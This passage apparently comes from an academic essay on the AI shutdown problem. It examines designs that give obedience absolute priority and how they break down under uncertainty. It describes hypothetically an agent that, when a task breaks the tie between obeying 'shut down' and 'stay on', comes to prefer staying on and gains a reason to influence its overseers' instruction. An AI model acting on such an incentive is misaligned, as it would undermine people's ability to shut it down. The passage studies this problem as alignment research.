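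This solution doesn't require a preferential gap between shutting down and staying on, so subagents have nothing to bargain over and the agent has nothing to investigate. Instead, the agent's preferences violate continuity, like those of the patient who always puts the chance of survival before avoiding pain.

Giving obedience absolute priority is difficult to combine with uncertainty. An agent that maximises its chance of obeying first will abandon a whole task to raise that chance from 99.9999 to 99.99991 percent. Designers could treat such small differences as ties, but enough of them add up to a large difference, so the ties would not be transitive. Designers also have to decide what the priority covers. If obeying "shut down" and obeying "stay on" count equally, the task breaks the tie, and the agent would prefer to be told to stay on. It could then have a reason to influence the instruction,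 unless avoiding such influence has the same priority as obeying. "Influence" has borderline cases, since an agent that does its work well also makes people less likely to shut it down.
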